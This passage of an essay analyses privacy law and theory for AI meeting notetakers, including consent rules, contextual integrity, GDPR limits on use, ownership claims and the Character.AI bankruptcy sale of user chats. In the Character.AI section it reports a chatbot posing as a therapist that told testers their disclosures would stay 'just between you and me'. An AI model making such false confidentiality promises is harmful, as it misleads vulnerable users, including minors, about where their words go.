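Many providers have written the one-participant view into their terms. Granola, a notetaking app that joins calls without a visible bot, tells customers that they "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". It offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert other participants, but both are off by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The plaintiff suing Granola quotes this line from its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Otter's similar clause covers "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Meta's guidelines ask wearers of its glasses to make clear when they are recording, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports.

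There is a sensible case for this arrangement. Ana knows who is on the call, where they are and what they expect, while the provider may have no way to reach Ben before the meeting. The same software is used under one-party and all-party laws. A company that sells a tape recorder doesn't ask everyone in earshot for permission. Some regulators also rely on users. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Norwegian and French guidance on smart glasses largely leaves it to wearers to inform the people around them.

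The case against this view is that it relies on Ana to inform Ben, and she often cannot do so properly. The plaintiffs suing Otter argue that the company buried this duty in a policy few participants ever see. Even a conscientious user may not know what to say. Granola uses anonymised data to improve its models by default on its free and business plans, and says it "cannot guarantee" that it did not use such data before a customer opted out. So Ana can't promise Ben that his words have stayed out of training. The Hamburg investigators found the recording light on the glasses practically invisible in sunlight, so the wearer would have to announce the recording aloud or wear a sign.

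If a company depends on other people's consent, ZwillGen advises it either to obtain that consent itself or to build the product so that nobody can use it without that consent. This seems right for anything the provider does for its own benefit. Ana can reasonably be left to say that she is recording, but only the provider knows what happens to the data afterwards and can make an alert the default.

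### How far a transcript resembles notes

Barnes & Thornburg describe Granola as an AI notepad, and Granola says it doesn't save audio. That leaves text, as with Ana's handwritten notes. Her notes could also contain Carla's diagnosis, survive for decades and end up in court, and a secretary who knows shorthand can take down a meeting almost word for word. The comparison with handwritten notes is therefore better than critics of notetakers sometimes acknowledge.

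The first weakness in this view is that software doesn't choose what to record as Ana does. She might write "Carla away until spring, reassign clients" and leave out Carla's cancer, but a verbatim transcript includes it, and Ben can't easily dispute the wording later. The transcript protects him if Ana misquotes him, but it also preserves a careless remark that she would never have written down.

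Search and permanence matter more as transcripts accumulate. Finding one sentence in ten years of notebooks takes days, and few people would bother, but with ten years of transcripts Ana could collect everything Ben has ever said about their manager in a few seconds. Harlan wrote that speakers count on their remarks staying obscure because few people hear them. A searchable archive removes much of that obscurity even if only Ana can open it.

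People may also speak differently in front of a notetaker. Justice White saw no persuasive evidence that the possibility of a hidden transmitter would change what a speaker said. But Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer, told Bussewitz that he won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. He is one lawyer with client secrets to protect, so his habit proves little about ordinary meetings. Still, few people would ask a colleague to stop taking notes by hand. In *Smart glasses*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, goes further and warns that constant doubt about whether someone is recording could lead to permanent self-censorship, though this is only a prediction.

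The comparison with notes fails most clearly when a company holds the record. If Ana's software transcribed the call on her laptop and sent nothing out, the transcript would still be verbatim, searchable and permanent, but only she would have it, and she could deal with most of Ben's remaining complaint by telling him about it. Once a provider stores the transcript, a business with its own staff, contractors and commercial interests has Ben's words too. Ben took a risk by talking to Ana, similar to the one James White took by talking to Harvey Jackson, but he never chose to confide in the provider.

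A defender can point out that Ana may usually show her notebook to anyone, including a software company. But she would have to decide to do it, and most people would think it wrong to hand over a page about Carla's cancer so that the company could improve its product. Her right to keep a record of the call doesn't settle whether the provider may use that record for its own purposes.

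## The view that limits on use matter more than consent

Some privacy scholars and regulators care less about who agreed to a recording than about what its holder does with it. They might let Ana's employer use the transcript to cover Carla's clients without Ben's consent, yet stop the provider from training on it even if Ana had ticked a box allowing that. In their view, most people know too little about such terms for their agreement to justify much, and Carla, whom nobody will ask, needs protection that doesn't depend on her agreement.

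### Carla's illness, one flow at a time

The theory behind this view is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum first set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that people keep their privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the setting where they shared it. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a chapter for social researchers, gives the example of medical records. Many patients don't mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor, but they would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because the records leave the surgery in both cases.

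*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes. Consent is only one of many possible conditions; lecture slides by Nissenbaum (2013) also list confidence, sale and a warrant.

A norm covers all five parameters, and a change in any of them can breach it. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in a public place. The camera changes a condition of the flow, even though the place and the information stay the same, because people can see a passer-by who looks at them but can't see whoever is watching through the camera. Defenders of the camera leave out this difference when they say that any passer-by could see the same people.

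Suppose Carla told Ben about her cancer as a friend. At every later step, the subject is still Carla and the information is still her diagnosis, but the other three parameters change.

| Sender | Recipient | Condition | Does it fit the norms of an office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Ben | In confidence | Yes |
| Ben | Ana | To arrange cover | Yes for her absence, doubtful for the diagnosis |
| Ana | The notetaker's provider | Under terms Carla has never seen | At most for producing the notes |
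| The provider | A colleague who missed the call | Automatically, because he was invited | No, unless he needs to know |
| The provider | Its own training set | For the company's benefit | No |

The first doubtful step, Ben telling Ana about Carla's diagnosis, involves no software. He had to say when Carla would be back, but not why she was away. No recording law covers that mistake, and his agreement to the notetaker wouldn't fix it. The emailed summary makes it worse by sending the diagnosis to people neither Carla nor Ben chose to tell.

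Training is a different kind of breach. A secretary who types up the minutes also learns about Carla, but only to produce the minutes. A provider that trains on them takes something colleagues said to organise their work and uses it to build a product. (Researchers also use the theory to test whether AI agents disclose too much.)

### Why its supporters distrust consent

Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies can't fix the consent model. The model assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they make a one-to-one bargain with a company. Ana makes such a bargain when she accepts a notetaker's terms, but Ben and Carla aren't part of it.

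The law professor Daniel Solove made the fullest case for this view in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). By "privacy self-management" he meant giving people notices and choices, then leaving them to weigh the costs and benefits. People often don't read the notices, don't understand them or misjudge the risks. Solove argued that even a careful and well-informed person would fail at this, because too many companies hold data about each of us, harmless facts become revealing when combined, and the harm may come years later from a use nobody had planned. Ben might sensibly agree to share each of forty transcripts without foreseeing that together they would show his employer he was losing interest in the job.

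Solove called the problem a dilemma because banning a use also takes it away from people who would knowingly choose it, so he didn't conclude that governments should decide for everyone. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposed that the law treat most privacy consent as doubtful, let it authorise less, and impose duties on companies that rely on it.

Other scholars have worked out what those duties might be. Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, who learn sensitive things from people who depend on them. He argued that such companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), would forbid companies to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Either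 proposal would stop a notetaker's provider from selling Ana's sales calls to her competitors, even if its terms allowed the sale.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors also owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may come from exploiting users' data. That conflict is milder for a notetaker that earns its money from subscriptions, though the company still benefits from training on users' conversations.

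For conversation data, I think the more serious gap is that loyalty is owed to the person who trusts the company, who is Ana.

Ben only tolerates the notetaker, and Carla may never have heard of it. A company loyal to Ana might help her search Ben's old remarks for something to use against him. A duty of confidence suits people like Ben and Carla better because it can bind those who receive the information. In English law, someone who receives information and knows, or ought to know, that it is confidential can owe a duty to the person it concerns, even without a contract between them. A company that processes meetings all day should expect to receive confidential information.

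### How European law limits use

The GDPR puts much of this view into law. An organisation that uses personal data needs one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or legitimate interests, whether its own or someone else's. For an ordinary office call, only consent and legitimate interests are realistic. Ben's employment contract doesn't require a verbatim transcript, because he can do his job without one. His consent is also suspect, because his employer has power over him.

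Under purpose limitation, even an organisation with a legal basis for processing data must collect it for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Under the GDPR, compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the setting and relationship in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people and any safeguards. This test is close to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

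Article 9 sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, including health data, and prohibits their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, duties under employment law or the needs of a legal claim. Legitimate interests is not an exception. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings all of it under the prohibition. Ben's one sentence could therefore make the prohibition apply to the entire transcript. The employer's safest course is to pause the software when talk turns to someone's health, or to delete the passage promptly.

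Article 14 also gives Carla a right that recording laws don't. When an organisation obtains a person's data from someone else, it must tell that person, within a month at the latest, what kinds of data it holds, why, who receives it and where it came from. Ana's employer has Carla's address and could easily notify her, although the notice might reveal that Ben had talked about her illness.

A provider that trains on the call for its own purposes has the same duty, but it may know only Carla's name. Under Article 14, an organisation doesn't have to inform people when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. In practice, the information would probably appear in a privacy policy that Carla has no reason to read.

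### The legitimate interests test, worked twice

To rely on legitimate interests, an organisation must have a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the effects on people's fundamental rights. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* summarises these three steps.

In the case of transcription, the employer has a lawful and ordinary interest in an accurate record of who is taking over which clients, but it is harder to show that a full transcript is necessary. A list of tasks would usually be enough, so the employer needs a reason to keep every word, such as a participant's poor memory or a negotiation in which the wording matters. It will seldom have a reason to keep the audio once somebody has checked the transcript.

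The balance then depends largely on what Ben could reasonably expect. The employer would probably pass the balancing test if Ana told him beforehand, the employer deleted the transcript after a few weeks, and managers couldn't search it for other purposes. It would probably fail if it kept everything indefinitely and let managers search for signs of disloyalty, even if Ben had heard the announcement and said nothing. Either way, processing the diagnosis needs an exception under Article 9.

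Training on the same call is harder to justify. Purpose limitation is the first obstacle, because Ben's colleagues recorded him to organise their work. The provider's interest in better software can be legitimate. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement issued with the European Data Protection Supervisor in February 2026, repeats the regulators' position that legitimate interests can support AI development in some cases. But the provider would have to show why recordings by paid volunteers, licensed speech or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. It could plausibly argue that they contain too little of the interruption and crosstalk of real meetings.

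At the balancing step, the provider can argue that training on one more call does most speakers little harm. But Ben has no dealings with the company, would not expect it to train on his words, and can't easily get them out of a model afterwards. Training on whole transcripts by default should therefore fail the test. A narrower use might pass, for example if the provider kept short clips without names to correct misheard words, told Ben first and gave him a working way to refuse. Another assessor could reach a different answer, because the test doesn't set how much each factor counts.

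### A use that consent cannot permit

The EU's AI Act sets a much firmer limit. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent. The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban addresses a problem that Nissenbaum raises about her own theory. She compares inference to a food chain, in which companies derive richer data from simpler data, and asks whether norms for the simpler data are enough to govern the richer data. Bare signals such as mouse clicks seem to have no meaning, so privacy norms don't cover them. Similarly, Ben might not care who receives the pitch of his voice until software uses it to report that he sounded resentful.

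But the ban has a large gap. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude software that infers emotion from written text alone. A notetaker that judged Ben resentful from his tone would break the rule, but one that used only the transcript might not, though the GDPR would still apply. Under the same guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not its customers'.

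### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. By December 2026 the package had not changed the GDPR, but its separate part on AI had become law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes that part as postponing deadlines in the AI Act from July. The emotion ban had already been in force for more than a year.

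The disputed part for conversation data is a proposed GDPR article on AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission's version would have recognised developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest, subject to necessity and balancing tests and an unconditional right to object. The EDPB thought the article unnecessary because current law already allows reliance on legitimate interest for AI in some cases. The member states also opposed it in April 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, industry groups complained in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that moving the point to an explanatory recital left businesses without the certainty they needed.

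The member states then reversed course and, on October 21, agreed a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. KIberblick reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because it refers to the existing legitimate interests rule. KIberblick's reading fits that reference better, but noyb has reason to worry that companies would treat a special article for AI as tipping the test in their favor.

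For Carla, the bigger change would be a new exception for sensitive data. KIberblick reports that it would apply only if such data were incidental and residual in the training material. A company that found the data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A provider training on meetings might then be able to rely on an exception to Article 9 that it lacks today. It is debatable whether Carla's diagnosis would count as incidental, since anyone who collects thousands of office conversations can expect some to mention illness.

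Ben could be worse off under the member states' text than under the Commission's plan. The member states' text relies on the GDPR's existing right to object, under which Ben must give reasons arising from his own situation and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. He also has to know that the company has his words. Employees could find this harder to discover, since Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

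All this may still change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament must agree its position before it can negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission.

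### Whose norms, and who weighs them

Contextual integrity depends on norms, and offices have not yet settled theirs for AI notetakers. Some teams expect a transcript of everything, while others would find that rude. Nissenbaum concedes that people often disagree most about a setting's aims and values, which she regards as its essence. There is also a danger that companies will create the norm themselves. If every meeting platform turns on transcription by default, people will come to expect it, and a provider could then cite that expectation as proof that transcription was appropriate.

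Nissenbaum answers that a common practice can still be illegitimate, and that it should be judged by whether it serves the people affected and the purpose of the setting. This test works well for training a model on Carla's diagnosis, because the training does nothing to help her colleagues cover her clients. It helps less when an employer wants to keep every transcript for two years, because managers and staff may disagree about what a meeting is for. Still, the *AutoMeet* participants were willing to be recorded on narrow terms, which suggests that people may agree on limits to use before they agree about recording.

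A second worry is that officials will forbid things people want. Ben might have a speech impairment and want to contribute his voice to help software understand people like him. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes a related complaint, arguing that European regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read new exemptions just as narrowly. Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by banning a use by default and letting people opt in with their own data. Ben could then donate his voice, but the provider would first have to remove Carla's diagnosis from the clip because it is not his data.

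The balancing test is harder to defend. The company that wants the data identifies its own interest, decides that no less intrusive method would work and estimates the harm to the people whose data it would use. Ben rarely sees the assessment, and a regulator may review it only after training has finished. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, and lawmakers could require it to publish its reasoning, but neither measure helps Ben much if nobody checks the assessment.

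Flat rules avoid this problem but sometimes prohibit a harmless use. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues preferred them for private communications. They advised the EU to leave legitimate interests out of the ePrivacy Regulation, which was later abandoned. Under their proposal, companies could analyse messages only where strictly necessary for a limited set of purposes, or with meaningful consent from everyone in the conversation.

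## The view that speakers own their conversations

Under the balancing test, Ben has to argue with the provider about its reasons for using his words. Some people think speakers own their conversations, which would make that argument unnecessary. The provider would need Ben's permission to use his words, and he could take them back. Under many notetakers' terms, however, the customer owns the content, meaning Ana or her employer.

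Supporters of this view use "ownership" in four ways. Some mean that speakers own the data as property, as they might own land or a car, and some mean that speakers hold copyright in the words. Others mean a shared claim over what was said in confidence, which friends recognise without any law. Still others mean legal rights, such as a right to deletion, that give people some of an owner's powers without making them legal owners.

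### Property, and the claim to be paid

The advantage of treating conversations as property is that a company has to ask before using them. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that someone who wants another person's property must agree a price before taking it, whereas a law that only awards damages lets a company take the data and wait to be sued. Under Lessig's rule, a provider that wanted to train on Ben's voice would have to make Ben an offer, even if Ana had ticked a box agreeing to it.

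Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues (2018) added an economic argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They wrote that technology companies treat data as a by-product of people's use of free services, when it is work that AI systems depend on. Payment would give people a reason to supply better data and a share of the income if AI takes over their jobs. They suggested that people organise in something like a trade union, because one person can't bargain with a large platform. The argument fits Ben's case quite well, because if he explains on the call how to handle a difficult client, a model that learns from thousands of such explanations may eventually do part of his job.

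His employer could reply that his wages already paid for that explanation. In that case, any fee for the recording might go to the employer. Carla did no work on the call, so the labour argument gives her no claim.

Pamela Samuelson, another law professor, raised a more basic difficulty in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000). People can normally sell their property, and the buyer can resell it, but someone who cares about privacy usually wants to prevent that. If Ben sold his recorded words outright, he would have no say over who bought them next. Owning them would also give him a financial reason to sell the sentence about Carla's cancer.

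Courts have been slow to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss*, a late-1970s case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, English judges held that the information in the paper wasn't property that could be stolen. Texas has since created a statutory property right in people's genetic test results, which became an issue when the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt. The company proposed to sell its business, including the data of about 13 million customers, for $305 million to a nonprofit headed by its co-founder. Texas law gives customers "exclusive control" over the use and disclosure of their results, so the state argued that nobody could pass them on without each customer's agreement.

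The judge in *23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2025) disagreed. He found that the company was selling only its own interest in the data, so a Texan who owned her results before the sale would still own them afterwards. He also reasoned that people exercise control by acting, such as by deleting their accounts, and that a customer who did nothing had not refused. His reading turned a property right into a right to opt out. It would help Ana, who can delete her account, much more than Ben, who has no account.

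### Copyright in letters and in talk

In 1741, English law settled who owns a letter, after the bookseller Edmund Curll printed the poet Alexander Pope's correspondence. In *Pope v Curll*, Lord Hardwicke held that the recipient of a letter might own the paper but didn't gain the right to publish the words. The rule still applies. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), the novelist J. D. Salinger stopped a biography that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters, even though the recipients or their heirs had placed them in university libraries. The biographer could still report the facts in them.

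Dividing a shared record by speaker is attractive. If Ben emails Ana, she can keep the emails, reread them and show them to a friend, but he keeps the copyright in whatever he wrote that is original enough to have one. When Ana's personal agent copies the emails to a provider, she can plausibly argue that anyone who sends an email expects the recipient's software to store and process it. It is harder for her to argue that Ben also gave the provider permission to train a model on his emails.

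Speech gets less protection. American copyright begins when the author, or someone the author has authorised, records a work in a lasting form. A conversation that nobody records therefore has no federal copyright. If Ana secretly records Ben, he still gets none, because he didn't authorise the recording. British law also requires a record, but under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 it doesn't matter whether the speaker permitted it. In London, Ben might therefore own the copyright in a long and original explanation that Ana's notetaker captured without his knowledge. A remark such as "Carla will be away until spring" is too short and ordinary for copyright in either country.

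New York's highest court considered a stronger claim in *Estate of Hemingway v. Random House* (1968). Ernest Hemingway's widow sued over a memoir in which his friend A. E. Hotchner reproduced years of their conversations. The court left open whether a speaker could ever own such remarks, but said he would at least have to mark them off from ordinary talk and show that he wanted to control their publication. Hemingway had done neither, and he had let Hotchner draw on their conversations in earlier articles. Few speakers would pass this test, because hardly anyone in a meeting marks off their remarks in this way.

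Copyright also protects wording but not facts, so a provider could comply with Ben's copyright and still store the fact that Carla has cancer.

### A confidence with several owners

Sandra Petronio, a communication scholar, set out communication privacy management theory in *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002). She found that people think they own their private information and that they have rules about who may know it. When they confide in someone, that person becomes a co-owner with a duty to follow the rules, which the two may discuss openly or leave unsaid. Petronio calls the trouble that follows a broken or misunderstood rule "boundary turbulence".

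Suppose Carla told Ben that he could say she was away but not why. He became a co-owner on those terms and broke them when he told Ana. The theory explains why Carla would probably be angrier with Ben than with the software. It also explains why Ana might feel she shouldn't repeat the diagnosis, even though Carla never asked her to keep it secret.

This theory describes how people treat secrets more convincingly than property or copyright does. But it describes expectations, which don't by themselves create legal duties. The provider also can't learn Carla's rule, because she stated it in an earlier conversation that nobody transcribed. The provider came to hold the secret by accepting Ana as a customer, without promising Carla anything.

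### Access, deletion and portability

The GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their data, correct it, have it deleted in some circumstances and sometimes move it to another service, though it doesn't say that they own it. An organisation must normally answer any of these requests within a month. These rights avoid Samuelson's problem because people can't sell them. The rights also belong to whoever the data describes, so Carla has them as well as Ben.

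In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, and that the comments were also the examiner's. On the same reasoning, Ben can ask for what he said on the call and what Ana said about him. Ana's employer may withhold parts if a copy would harm somebody else's rights, but it would struggle to justify withholding what Ben heard on the call. Carla can ask for the sentence about her illness and where it came from, although the employer would have to weigh Ben's interests before naming him.

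The right to portability, which is meant to help people switch companies, is narrower. It covers only data that a person has provided, and only where the organisation relies on that person's consent or on a contract with them. If the employer relies on legitimate interests to transcribe the call, Ben can't use this right. If Ana has her own contract with a notetaker, she may be able to export her transcripts, including Ben's side of the conversation, to a competing service. In their *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2017), European regulators say that the new service may not use other people's data for its own purposes, such as marketing, but Ben's words can still go to a company he didn't choose.

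The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps Ben even less, because the relevant rights belong to customers. It lets people who own, rent or lease a connected product, such as a car or a pair of smart glasses, obtain data that the product generates. An explanatory recital excludes recorded content, so the wearer of the glasses could probably demand the sensor logs but not the footage of Ben. The Act also requires cloud services to let customers switch to a competitor, and bars them from charging for the switch from January 12, 2027. Ana's employer could probably use these rules to move its archive of transcripts.

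Californian law has a different gap because its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. Carla's diagnosis came from Ben, so she couldn't use that right to remove it.

### Ben asks for the transcript to go

Suppose Ben regrets what he said and asks the employer to delete the transcript. Ana wants to keep it because Ben agreed on the call to take over three of Carla's clients, and she suspects he will deny it.

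Ben can use the GDPR's right to object. If the employer has no compelling grounds to refuse, it must delete his data, except what it needs for a legal claim. While it decides, he can insist that it only store the transcript. The employer doesn't have to keep or delete the whole file, so it can decide on each part separately.

| Part of the record | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and any voiceprint | Delete | A checked and labelled transcript makes them unnecessary |
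| Ben's remark about Carla's treatment | Delete | Nobody needs the diagnosis to arrange cover |
| Ben's promise to take three clients | Keep for a limited time | The employer needs to know who is responsible for them |
| Ana's own remarks | Mostly keep | They are chiefly her data, unless they repeat what Ben wants removed |
| Copies sent to outside guests | Tell the guests about the deletion | The law requires this unless it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
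| The provider's training copy | The provider must answer separately | It is the controller for that use |

Neither gets everything they asked for. Ana keeps the part of the transcript containing the promise, which she has a good reason to want, and Ben removes most of what could embarrass him. This seems better than giving the file to a single owner, but it depends on someone editing the transcript, and the edit may come too late if the provider has already trained a model on the call.

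### When everyone has a claim

The main objection to ownership, which Ben's request illustrates, is that a conversation belongs to several people at once. *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), by Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, describes three ways in which one person's privacy depends on others. A friend may reveal something about you, as Ben did about Carla. A company may infer things about you from people who resemble you, or from how you differ from everyone else. For example, if nine people in a team let software analyse their mood and the tenth refuses, the refusal may attract attention.

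Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) takes the objection further, arguing that companies value data mainly because it reveals how groups of people behave. If a provider learns from Ben's calls how people talk before they resign, it can apply the pattern to workers who have never met him. Paying Ben for his data or giving him a veto wouldn't protect those workers, and he could harm them by selling the data.

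One reply is that people often share property, but shared ownership requires rules about what each owner may do alone. American copyright law lets each owner of a joint work license it without asking the others, as long as they share the profits. British law requires them all to agree. Under the American rule, Ana could give the transcript to the provider even if Ben objected, much as one-party consent allows. Under the British rule, Ben would have a veto, as he does under all-party consent. So calling them both owners doesn't settle whether one-party or all-party consent is right.

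Supporters could instead let each speaker control only their own lines. This works for a voice clip but often fails for a dialogue. If Ben withdrew his sentence about the cancer treatment, Ana's reply, "How is she coping with the chemo?", would still reveal it.

A more promising reply is to exercise the rights collectively. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), proposed that people pool their data rights under a trustee who must act in their interests. Elected works councils in German workplaces already do something similar, since they have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. A council could refuse to let calls be used for AI training and demand their deletion after a month. It would represent Carla even though she wasn't in the meeting, but it wouldn't represent a client whom Ben discussed. Viljoen prefers democratic public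 institutions because they can also take account of people who contributed no data.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell substantially all its assets, including its users' chats. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes the proposed sale as "free and clear" of other people's claims.

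Users had reason to think their chats would stay private. The company stated in its policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. Its chatbots made stronger promises. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes one that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Another told users it would share nothing without their explicit permission. The company argued that its policy still permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous".

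The wording matters because of section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal information to an unaffiliated buyer, the sale must either be consistent with the policy or go through a further check. A consumer privacy ombudsman then advises the court, and the judge considers the circumstances and whether anyone has shown that the sale would break another law. In the 23andMe case, the judge held that only the formal policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy counts. On that reading, the chatbot therapist's promise has no effect at this step. But he also held that a permissive policy doesn't excuse a company from state privacy laws. The Delaware court doesn't have to follow him on either point.

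The U.S. Trustee, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for an ombudsman in October. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, but later ordered the appointment, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states had also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract of November 5 included none of them.

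On November 14 Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for its consumer platform at $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract the two companies signed two days later. The contract required a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protect the buyer from claims over users' earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about how it would treat the data afterwards.

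Forty-two attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to a plan to auction Character AI users' private chats. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice, reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats were about self-harm and suicide. The buyer would receive the chats along with users' IP addresses. Constantin reports that it would also receive the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. The attorneys general objected mainly because the buyer would have no duty to honour requests for deletion.

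They got part of what they wanted. The bidder's backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and after that disclosure the ombudsman and the U.S. Trustee dropped their objections to its role as opening bidder. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction. The company's December 2 announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s or any data associated with them. As of December 5, 2026, the court had not ruled on the sale, and the approval hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

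The company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running, and that the data moves with the platform so people can still open their accounts and old chats. This argument has some merit, because users would also lose out if their chat histories disappeared. The 23andMe judge similarly wrote that the deal before him involved a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025).

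But 23andMe's buyer agreed to keep the old privacy policy, preserve customers' deletion rights permanently and offer jobs to all the staff. In Character.AI's case, the announcement calls the buyer "committed" to high privacy standards but doesn't mention deletion requests or training. The difference may matter legally. Lawyers cited in Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025) said state privacy laws exempt bankruptcy transfers from their rules on selling data as long as the buyer takes the data under the seller's privacy terms. A buyer that refused those terms would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

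A court could instead require each user's consent. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman Neil Richards, one of the two law professors who proposed a duty of loyalty, recommended that the company get customers to opt in. The Missouri bankruptcy court refused to require this. The judge thought that the sale would change little for customers, that an opt-in rule might prevent the sale, and that the company could restructure in a way that needed no consent. Richards also wanted the buyer barred from using data against customers' best interests. The judge replied that a bankruptcy court couldn't set up a system to enforce such a duty and suggested taking the idea to legislators. California failed to get the sale paused (White and Williams, *23andMe Sale Update*) and dropped its appeal in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025).

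The Character.AI price also counts against the argument that data is labour. Even if the buyer paid the full $32 million for the chats and nothing for the brand, the app or the AI models, that would come to less than $2 for each American account not registered to a minor. Bankruptcy auctions often fetch low prices, so this is weak evidence of what the chats are worth to an AI developer. Still, it suggests that most people would earn very little from selling their conversations.

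### From chatbots to calls between people

A chat with software has only one human participant, who has an account and can delete it before a sale. About 1.9 million 23andMe customers deleted their accounts during the company's bankruptcy. If a notetaker's provider went bankrupt, Ana could delete her account, but Ben and Carla might never hear about the sale. The privacy rule in section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code might also not cover them. The Code limits its definition of personal information to details that someone gave the company to obtain a product or service, mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Ben was at work and obtained nothing from the provider.

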